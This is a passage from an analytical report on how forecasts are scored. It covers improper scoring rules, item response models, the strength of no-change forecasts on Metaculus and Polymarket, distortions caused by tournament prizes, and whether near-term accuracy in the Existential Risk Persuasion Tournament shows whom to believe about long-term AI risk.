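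Credit for timing can also make a score improper. Sempere and Lawsen show this for Cultivate's method with a question that is open for a year, about an event that has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week and no chance after that. If the event happens, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports p for the two weeks and zero afterwards has an expected score of

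0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest at p = 74%, although she believes 10%. The same thing could happen with a question about a sudden AI-enabled attack, and an agency with a 20% threshold would act on a risk that the forecaster herself put at half that level. The score that Schuler and colleagues propose has the same weakness when an event can close a question early, because it too depends on how long the question actually stayed open.

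The company Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. The company had pointed it out during the original tournament, but the other participants voted against correcting it. Good Judgment's own platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

The remedy is to weight each forecast by the share of the question's scheduled duration that it covers. The two weeks then make up 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens, and 10% becomes the best report. But a question that closes early now counts for less. If criminals attack in the second week, a forecaster who gave the right warning gains only 1/26 as much as she would from the same daily lead over a full year, even though such an early attack may be the one the agency most needed to be warned about.

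### Item response models

Educational testers face a similar problem when pupils answer different questions, and they have developed statistical models to deal with it. An item response model estimates each person's ability and each question's properties together. In a common version, a person with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. Researchers call a the question's "discrimination", which is different from a forecaster's discrimination. For a question with b = 1 and two people with abilities of 0 and 2, the chances of answering correctly are 12% and 88% if a = 2, so their answers are strong evidence of who is better. If a = 0.2, the chances are 45% and 55%, and their answers are very weak evidence.

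Bo and colleagues adapted this model to forecasts by estimating the probability that a person will earn each possible Brier score. The estimate of a forecaster's ability depends on the sum of her Brier scores, each weighted by how well the question separates forecasters. They first fitted the model to 241 of the most active people in the Good Judgment Project and 157 yes-or-no questions. Estimates based on the first three years predicted people's Brier scores in the fourth year better than their earlier average Brier scores did.

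Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu ran another test in 2021, with data from two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. They compared an item response model with two simpler ways of measuring past accuracy, and combined each measure with people's activity, test results and background to predict how accurate they would be on later questions:

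| | Season 1: 216 volunteers, 80 earlier questions | Season 2: 409 paid workers, 200 earlier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Item response model | 57% | 53% |
| Simpler model adjusting for difficulty and timing | 41% | 48% |
| Scores adjusted for difficulty only | 34% | 41% |

The percentages show how much of the difference between forecasters each combination explained. The item response model did best in both seasons, but its advantage almost disappeared when the researchers used the estimates to give better forecasters more weight in a combined forecast. Nearly all the improvement came from having some measure of skill, and the more elaborate measures added little. The model's ability estimates were also no more stable than ordinary scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that scores on one half of the first season's questions correlated at 0.36 with scores on the other half, compared with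 0.30 for the item response estimates. In the second season the figures were 0.54 and 0.53.

These models were built to find people who will do well on more questions of the same kind, and the evidence suggests that they do this at least as well as a plain average. That is a good reason to use them when an organiser's questions all matter about equally.

### Difficulty is not importance

Some difficult questions aren't worth asking. For example, nobody can predict whether a company's share price will end the month on an odd or an even number of cents, but no decision depends on the answer. An item response model rightly gives this question almost no weight, because skilled forecasters do no better on it than unskilled ones.

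The model would give just as little weight to an attack that took every forecaster by surprise, because a question on which everyone scores badly doesn't help to separate them. That is reasonable for comparing their skill, but the agency has still lost 5 and needs to know that none of these forecasters would have warned it.

The case of A and B could turn out worse still. Suppose most people who do well on the 95 routine questions also say 1% on the attacks, as A does, while those who do badly on the routine questions are like B. The model estimates ability almost entirely from the routine questions, so it will rate the people like A as more able. Those people would then do worse than the people like B on the three attacks that happened. Bo and colleagues don't allow a question's weight to be negative, so the model would push the weights of those three questions towards zero. The forecasts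 that led to the agency's loss of 15 would hardly affect A's rating.

Bo and colleagues state that this result assumes all the questions draw on the same underlying expertise. Predicting launch dates and predicting criminals' behaviour may well be separate skills. An organiser who suspected this could fit a model with two kinds of ability, which might show that B is better at predicting attacks, but five questions about attacks would provide little evidence. The model also couldn't be used to determine which ability the agency should care about, because neither the forecasts nor the outcomes include the cost of a backup system or the damage from an attack. Someone has to supply those figures separately, as a later section does when it re-scores A and B with importance weights.

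## Why does forecasting no change score well, and what does it miss?

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, tried to forecast tornadoes. Up to twice a day he judged whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured them. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results that Finley published that July:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
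|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The percentage of correct forecasts counts a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad, which suits only a user with a threshold of 50%. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents all the damage from a tornado. If the damage is 2, following Finley costs 146 (100 for precautions and 46 for the tornadoes he missed), while ignoring him costs 102. If the damage is 5, as it was for the agency in earlier sections, following him costs 215 and ignoring him costs 255. For anyone with a threshold between 0.85% and 28%, following his forecasts is better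 than always or never taking precautions.

Finley could have raised his percentage of correct forecasts by withdrawing some of his warnings. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that if Finley had withdrawn about half of them at random, he would have been right 97.4% of the time but caught 14 tornadoes instead of 28. Random guessing with as many warnings as Finley originally issued would have caught about two, so he had real skill. He may even have had more than the table shows, because weather stations were sparse and some of his 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes nobody reported.

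The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure in the same year. It is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51) minus the share of occasions without a tornado on which he forecast one (72 of 2,752). Finley scores 0.523, and someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first analysis of the monetary value of weather forecasts.

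A proper scoring rule also puts Finley ahead, once his forecasts are turned into probabilities. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and 0.85% of his other forecasts. Using those rates as his probabilities, his mean Brier score would have been 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for someone who gave the average rate of 1.8% every time. The gap is only 0.0026, even though Finley caught more than half the tornadoes and the other forecaster gave no useful warning of any. When events are rare, the Brier score ranks a skilled forecaster above someone who always expects no change, but the margin can be too small to distinguish from luck.

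### How often nothing happens

A status-quo forecast predicts that things will stay as they are, with little regard to the particular question. The closest available measure of how often such forecasts come true is the share of yes-or-no questions that resolve No. Metaculus puts this share at 70% for its main list of questions, and *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives about the same figure. Two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) counts outcomes on both exchanges up to the end of 2025, and Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* reports Polymarket's own total.

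| Questions | Share resolved No | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, main list | 70% | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, tournament for AI forecasting systems, April to June 2025 | 80% | Metaculus |
| Polymarket, all markets | 73% | Protos |
| Polymarket, politics | 69% | Le |
| Kalshi, all markets | 62% | Le |
| Kalshi, weather | 76% | Le |

A question can resolve No even when something has changed. If ten people stand for an office and an exchange lists a contract on each, nine contracts resolve No whoever wins. A question can also resolve Yes because nothing changed, such as one about whether a minister will still be in office in June.

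A count of resolved questions slightly understates how often nothing happens if it includes questions whose deadlines haven't passed. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve Yes this year, but it can't resolve No until 2030. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found 35 questions that had resolved Yes early in this way among 2,018 Metaculus questions resolved by August 2024. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including the 35 questions made events look 1.5 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts.

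A forecaster who knows these rates can do fairly well from them alone. In the 2025 Metaculus tournament, forecasting 20% on every yes-or-no question would have earned a mean Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50%. Experienced forecasters recommend starting this way. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a 2012 post by a Good Judgment Project participant, lists favouring the status quo as its first tool. The participant argues that many tournament questions are about possibilities in the news, and that people overrate possibilities they have just read about. One question asked whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race before 10 April 2012. Her party was struggling to collect the endorsements she needed, but a shortage of endorsements had kept its candidate off the ballot only once before, in 1981, and she stayed in the race.

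Metaculus gives its own AI forecasters, or bots, the same advice, asking them in their prompt to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". One of these bots came second out of 96 in the 2025 tournament. Another, which used the same prompt with an older language model, came 82nd, so the advice can't explain much of the better bot's success.

The strategy earns much less against opponents who already know the rates. In April 2026 the artist and software engineer Sterling Crispin released a program that only buys No on Polymarket, and Protos reports that it has been losing money. If 73% of markets resolve No, buying No in all of them at an average of 73 cents would break even. Crispin set the program to pay no more than 65 cents, but when other traders price No that low, they often have a reason to expect the event.

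People who forecast change are often wrong, even when they are skilled or have money at stake. Metaculus' professional forecasters gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, but he didn't. The bots gave 20%, which Metaculus attributes to the weight they put on the status quo. This is only one question, and Metaculus chose it as one of the bots' biggest wins, but traders show a similar tendency across thousands of political contracts. Le estimates that a political contract on Kalshi that costs 70 cents a week before it resolves pays out about 83% of the time. By the same formula, one that costs 30 cents pays out about 17% of the time, so traders overrate the less likely outcome.

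The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* reports that only 14% of large bets at 35 cents or less succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems of bad judgement among people who back unlikely outcomes, because many of those bets may have cost far less than 35 cents and so needed to win less often to break even.

Forecasting no change is therefore usually the right starting point, but a forecaster can stick with it too long. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that participants in the Good Judgment Project both underreacted and overreacted to news, and that underreacting hurt their accuracy more.

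### Why a tournament rarely exposes the strategy

The cost of forecasting no change appears when there is a discontinuity, a change much larger or faster than the recent record suggests. Suppose one question in 20 carries a 10% chance of a discontinuity and the other 19 carry none. Fay can tell which questions are which, so she says 10% on the risky ones and 0% on the rest. Gus knows only the overall rate and says 0.5% every time. Their expected Brier scores are

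Fay: (1/20) × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045

Gus: 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975

Fay's lead is 0.000475 per question, but her forecasts are far more useful than that suggests to someone who can spend 1 to prevent a loss of 50, and who should therefore act when the probability is above 2%. Over 100 questions, someone who follows Gus takes no precautions and loses 25 on average, while someone who follows Fay takes five precautions and loses only the 5 spent on them.

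Gus will still finish ahead in most tournaments of 100 questions. There is a 59% chance that none of the five risky questions leads to a discontinuity, since 0.9⁵ = 0.59. In that case Fay's scores add up to 0.05 and Gus's to 0.0025. An organiser would see that Fay had given five warnings and that no discontinuity had followed.

To find how many questions it would take to tell them apart, compare Fay's average lead with the luck involved. On a risky question she gains 0.18 on Gus if the discontinuity happens and loses 0.01 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of her lead on such a question is

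0.19 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.057.

Her lead hardly varies on the other questions. After n independent questions, of which n/20 are risky, her total lead averages 0.000475n with a standard deviation of 0.057√(n/20). Her lead is twice its standard error when

0.000475n = 2 × 0.057√(n/20),

which gives n = 2,880. At 100 questions a year, that would take nearly 29 years.

The log score penalises Gus more for saying 0.5% before a discontinuity, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 740. An organiser could instead add up what the user with the 2% threshold would have lost by following each forecaster, but that would still take about 1,100 questions. No score can remove the luck, because 100 questions contain only 0.5 discontinuities on average. Asking only risky questions would help, but the organiser would need to be able to identify them, which is the skill Fay has and Gus lacks.

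Real samples of AI questions are far smaller. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* describes a simulation based on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, which found that the Metaculus community's forecasts would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time even if they had been perfectly calibrated. Luck can easily move an average over 64 questions by a few hundredths, which is far more than Fay's lead of less than one two-thousandth.

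One breakthrough in AI could also settle dozens of questions at once. By the formula in the previous section, if Fay's leads on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.01, a tournament of any length would provide no more evidence than 100 independent questions, so it could not reach 2,880.

Something like this happened on Metaculus early in the Covid pandemic. In a forum comment, Dubrawski quotes a rough count by Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's founders. Of the yes-or-no questions that resolved between 1 March and 10 July, 54% resolved Yes, compared with about 30% historically. Someone who relied on the historical rate and forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.31 over those months, worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50%. The strategy failed on many questions at once, but largely because of a single event, and a tournament that ended in February would not have revealed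 the weakness.

Many small probabilities can also add up to a large one. Gus's forecasts of 0.5% on 100 independent questions imply a 39% chance of at least one discontinuity, but a reader who looked at them one by one might conclude that nothing would happen. Polymarket sells contracts that each cover a list of unlikely events, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and pay out if none of them occurs. When Protos reported on these contracts, traders gave only a 56% chance that nothing on the 2026 list would happen.

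### No change in the level or in the trend

A forecaster who starts from "no change" has to decide what she expects to stay the same. In 2012 the Good Judgment Project asked whether the number of Syrian refugees registered with the United Nations would exceed 250,000 before April 2013. The number was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day. Someone who expected the total to stay the same would have said No, while someone who expected the daily increase to stay the same would have said Yes. The total passed 250,000 six months before the deadline. In a 2012 post, one participant was puzzled that several team-mates had given Yes only a 75% chance, since No would have required the flow of refugees to stop almost at once.

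The difference matters for AI because many measures of AI rise every year. Suppose the best score on a test of AI models is 40% and has been rising by 2 points a month. A forecaster who expects no change in the level predicts 40% a year from now, and one who expects the trend to continue predicts 64%. A discontinuity might take the score to 90%. If organisers ask whether the score will pass 50%, a Yes would show that the first forecaster was wrong, but not whether the trend continued or a discontinuity occurred. A question about 80% would distinguish the two, but it will resolve No in most years and reward both forecasters.

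In a 2021 contest, forecasters expected AI progress but missed most of it. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI models would do on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The median forecast for June 2022 was about 13%, but Google's model Minerva reached about 50%. The median forecast was therefore 37 points too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 43 points too low. If Steinhardt had asked only whether the score would pass 10%, their error would not have shown.

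Sometimes forecasters can extend either of two past patterns. Metaculus asked whether youth unemployment in China would exceed 18.0% in August 2024. The rate had jumped in July, but in earlier years it had fallen at that time of year. The professional forecasters relied on the seasonal pattern and gave a 6% chance. The bots gave 62%, expecting that the July rise might continue, and the rate did exceed 18.0%. Metaculus chose this example too because the bots did unusually well on it, so it is weak evidence about which pattern is the better guide in general.

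Good forecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than other people do. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others about the future of AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes results that the institute published in February 2026. The panel had forecast when AI systems would beat the forecasting accuracy that superforecasters achieved in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

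Early results on a forecast like this tend to favour whoever gave the latest date. Suppose one person's median date is two years away, another's is seven, and both think the event is equally likely to happen in any year if it hasn't happened already. The first person then gives it a 29% chance in the coming year and the second gives it 9%. If it doesn't happen that year, their Brier scores are 0.086 and 0.009, which puts the second person well ahead. The second person would have that lead after one year even if the event happened in the second year, when the first person expected it. A later section covers how far short-term accuracy can settle disagreements about long-term AI risk, and includes a comparison of forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with an algorithm that predicted no change.

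### Prizes for coming first

Average scores give forecasters little reason to warn of rare events, but prizes for the top places can push them to exaggerate. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a post from November 2020, gives the example of a contest with a prize only for first place. One question asked by how much Joe Biden would win or lose Georgia. A close result was the most likely, but most contestants would predict that, so someone might have a better chance of winning the prize by predicting a large margin.

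Even when everyone is honest, the winner of a forecasting tournament may not be among the most accurate forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random, ranging from 0 percentage points for the best contestant to 30 for the worst. Between two contestants, the more accurate one usually won. For example, a contestant who was off by 10 points beat one who was off by 15 points 78% of the time. Yet the winner of the whole tournament was most likely to be about the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

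Aldous considers 100 questions that each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always scores exactly 25, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, but she has about a 15% chance of beating 25 by luck. With hundreds of such contestants, some will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster. The most accurate contestants all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so none of them can be especially lucky.

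The paradox depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When even the best contestants missed by 15 points, the more accurate forecasters won more often, though less often than one might expect. This second result is more relevant to hard questions about AI, where probably nobody is close to the true probabilities. Aldous also assumed that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

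The superforecasters' record suggests that tournaments can identify skill. Critics expected them to fall back towards the average once their luck ran out, but Tetlock and colleagues found no such decline from one year to the next. Picking dozens of people by their results on many questions depends less on luck than picking a single winner. But the Good Judgment Project also put the superforecasters in elite teams, which may have raised their scores and hidden some decline. In the panel's survey on ForecastBench, one respondent saw the same kind of luck in tests of AI forecasting systems. Researchers test several systems every two weeks, and "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

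Adding more questions reduces the role of luck. In reply to the 2020 post, someone from Metaculus suggested that more than 20 would probably make winning with extreme forecasts very unlikely. But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a prize for first place can distort forecasts however many questions there are. In their example, one contestant knows the true probability of every event, while her rivals know nothing and say about 50%. She will probably win unless she is unlucky, and she can reduce that risk by moving her forecasts towards theirs. If she thinks an event has a 10% chance, saying 30% gives her a better chance of winning, but an agency with a 20% threshold would then pay for a precaution that she thinks unnecessary.

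Weaker contestants have the opposite incentive. Suppose a contest has a single event, and the informed contestant knows it has a 20% chance of happening. Her uninformed rival would win only 20% of the time by forecasting 50%, but 35% of the time by forecasting 0% or 100% at random. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and neither can predict the other's forecasts well. They think this may hold in geopolitical tournaments, which have a moderate number of questions.

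Fay would have no chance of winning a prize for first place if five gamblers entered her tournament and each picked a different one of the five risky questions, said 90% on it and copied Gus on everything else. Gus would win if there were no discontinuities. If there were any, a gambler who guessed right would win, with a score of 0.01 on a question where Fay scored 0.81. Someone with the 2% threshold who hired the winner to forecast in the next tournament would lose 25 on average by following Gus, or 21 by following a gambler who used the same strategy again, compared with 5 by following Fay.

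The 2020 post suggests replacing the prize for first place with a lottery in which people with better scores get more tickets. Contestants would then do best by aiming for a good expected score, and exaggerating would no longer help. The number of tickets has to rise steeply enough as scores improve to make careful work worthwhile, which is difficult when events are rare. For example, if each contestant's number of tickets were 100 minus her total Brier score, Fay would expect 99.55 tickets and Gus 99.50.

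## Does accuracy on near-term questions show whom to believe about long-term AI risk?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100 until that year, or at all if extinction happens. People deciding whose estimate to trust therefore look at how well forecasters do on questions that resolve within a few years, and assume that the skill carries over to long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 partly to test that assumption.

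### The tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and other sources. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among them. Other accounts are less precise. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes 170 people, half superforecasters and half experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that there were about 100 superforecasters (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). Early descriptions give 59 questions, while the institute now counts 172, apparently because many of the 59 asked about several dates.

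Everyone had to estimate the risks of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and could answer more. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, debated them in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had said. They could revise their forecasts at every stage. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions resolving in 2024 and 2030, for persuasive arguments, and for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method discussed in a later section. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

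In the table, "catastrophe" means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

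The agreement about natural causes suggests that the experts weren't more alarmed about everything. Where there was a long record, both groups used it and reached the same answer. AI has no such record, and the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from it differ by a factor of eight. They argued for months, with prizes for changing other people's minds, but hardly narrowed the gap. A government that would pay for a safeguard if the risk were above 1% would act on the experts' figure but not on the superforecasters'.

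Karger warns that the truth may not lie between the two figures. People have little practice with very small probabilities, and their answers can depend on how the question is asked. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks.

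The participants may also be unrepresentative. According to other comments there, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on those risks to take part.

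### What had happened by mid-2025

Thirty-eight questions had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The three tests are MATH, the set of competition problems described earlier; MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension.

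| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts missed by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

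The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The typical participant nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, on which such rules do well, as the previous section explains. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no such evidence that it beat the trend rule.

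The institute then divided participants into four groups by accuracy, compared the groups' estimates of risk for 2100, and found no pattern. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Why accuracy and views of risk were unrelated

In 2024, before most of the answers were known, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected "a muddy picture". He and his colleagues had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and the two groups' median forecasts on the near-term questions hardly differed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If a worried forecaster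 and an unworried one give the same probability to a test result, the result can't favour either of them. The choice of questions is therefore much of the explanation, and even a perfect measure of accuracy might have revealed little about whom to believe.

Accuracy was not perfectly measured, though, and a real relationship could have escaped notice. Suppose that among people in general forecasting skill has a correlation of 0.3 with estimates of AI risk, in whichever direction. The participants were a select group, so their skill probably varied less than the public's. If it varied half as much, the correlation among them would be

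0.3 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.3² + 0.3² × 0.5²) = 0.16.

Scores on a few dozen questions are also an imprecise measure of skill. In the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, scores on the two halves of the questions had a correlation of 0.36. If the scores here were no more reliable, the correlation of 0.16 would shrink again, to 0.16 × √0.36, or 0.09. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. The institute would have detected a correlation of 0.09 less than a quarter of the time, and even less often if people skipped many of the 38 questions.

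The comparison of four groups has the same weakness. Each group had about 42 people, and a 95% interval for the median of 42 estimates runs from roughly the 15th lowest to the 15th highest. Estimates of extinction risk vary enormously between people. If a typical participant's estimate differs from the median by a factor of ten, the interval runs from about 40% of the median to 2.4 times the median, so the comparison could easily miss a twofold difference between groups.

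Each participant's score also averaged across subjects, combining forecasts of hydrogen prices with forecasts of AI performance on mathematics tests. There is little reason to think that skill at forecasting hydrogen prices is good evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Scoring people on the AI questions alone would avoid this problem but leave very few questions, most of which depended on how fast language models improved. By the formula for overlapping questions given earlier, four questions with an average correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.6 unrelated ones.

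The result does rule out a strong relationship among these participants. With 169 people, an observed correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15, or between −0.25 and 0.25 after allowing for unreliable scores. Differences in near-term skill would then account for at most about 6% of the variation in their estimates of risk. The result doesn't support arguing that AI risk must be low, or high, because accurate forecasters think so.

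Another measure of skill did correlate with views of risk. Participants who were better at predicting what others in the tournament would say gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. This is weak evidence about the risks themselves, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone with an unusually high estimate is therefore likely to predict others' answers badly, whether or not she is right about AI. Karger and colleagues did find that the participants most worried about AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was.

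### Should the AI results count in the experts' favour?

The overall scores were equal, but the experts were clearly less wrong about AI. One could argue that only the AI questions matter to someone worried about AI, and that the experts' estimate of 3% should now carry more weight. How much more depends on whether the four outcomes in the table count as four pieces of evidence or as one.

This comparison treats each group as a single forecaster. The experts' probability for the Olympiad result was 3.7 times the superforecasters', and the ratios for the three tests were between 2.2 and 3.5. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by 65 to 1. If all four happened for the same reason, they would count as about one typical outcome, and the evidence would favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. The second figure is surely closer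 to the truth, because MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics and models from the same few companies produced all four results.

A reader who started out trusting the two groups equally would have put the risk of extinction from AI at 1.7%, the average of their forecasts of 3% and 0.38%. If she then favored the group that forecast 3% by 3 to 1, her estimate would rise to 2.3%, and at 65 to 1 it would rise to just under 3%. Both calculations assume that the group that understands progress on tests also understands the danger, which is what the two sides disagree about.

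The experts' lead may also reflect a tendency to expect too much progress in whatever they study. They expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on hydrogen and carbon capture. If specialists generally have this tendency, those in a field that happens to be advancing quickly will look perceptive for a while. We can't establish the tendency from two fields or rule it out from four related successes.

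Scott Alexander also objected, in a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that events already seemed to support the experts. The median superforecaster had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and a leak suggested that GPT-4 had cost $63 million. But most participants on both sides expected human-level AI by 2100. They disagreed about whether it would then cause a catastrophe, and faster progress is little evidence either way.

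The institute's follow-up survey allows a rough check. When superforecasters supposed that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even superforecasters who became convinced that AI was advancing quickly would remain well below the experts' 3%. The increase closes about a quarter of the gap in percentage points, or nearly half in ratio terms, since an eightfold difference becomes threefold. The experts' estimate would presumably also rise somewhat on the same supposition. The superforecasters' revision could still matter a good deal, because a government with a threshold of 0.5% would ignore a risk of 0.38% but act on one of 1%.

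Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament and was more worried than most, gave a similar figure. He guessed that about half the disagreement in his part of the tournament was over how powerful AI would become this century. Many superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Rapid progress since then is evidence against that reason for a low estimate of risk, but not against other reasons participants gave, such as confidence that governments would restrict dangerous systems or that researchers would learn to make AI pursue human aims.

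AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A model's success at mathematics does not show which group is right, because a model could do well on such tests without changing the economy that much.

In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. Some of them put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and others put it at 0.12%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of that gap. The sceptics' doubts were largely about timing. They put the chance of an AI disaster within the next thousand years at 30%, while the worried group put it at 40%. A disaster here means extinction or the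 loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing.

People with good forecasting records do not all agree with the tournament's superforecasters about AI risk. A contributor to the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points to Samotsvety, a group with an excellent forecasting record and much higher estimates of the risk. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2022 the Metaculus community put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6%, compared with 2% among the superforecasters, though he suspects that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such catastrophes.

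The experts' smaller errors are a fair reason to prefer their forecasts of how soon AI will be able to do something, but a much weaker reason to prefer their 3% estimate of long-term AI risk to the 0.38% estimate.

### How accuracy changes with distance

The tournament's near-term questions resolve sooner than its long-term ones and are also about different things. Tests of long-range forecasting can help to separate the effects of timing and subject matter, but there are few of them. According to a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, old forecasts are often too vague to score, and the statistics needed to check a precise one may no longer exist.

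Philip Tetlock's best-known study of expert judgement covered events one to five years ahead. Experts and non-experts were both less accurate about more distant events, and how quickly their accuracy fell depended on the region and the subject. Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he could score them all. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

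In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 people did the same, and also estimated how likely various borders were to change. The researchers chose subjects on which change is slow but not negligible. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved Yes.

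| | Experts' mean Brier score | Others' mean Brier score | Growth in error per year of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
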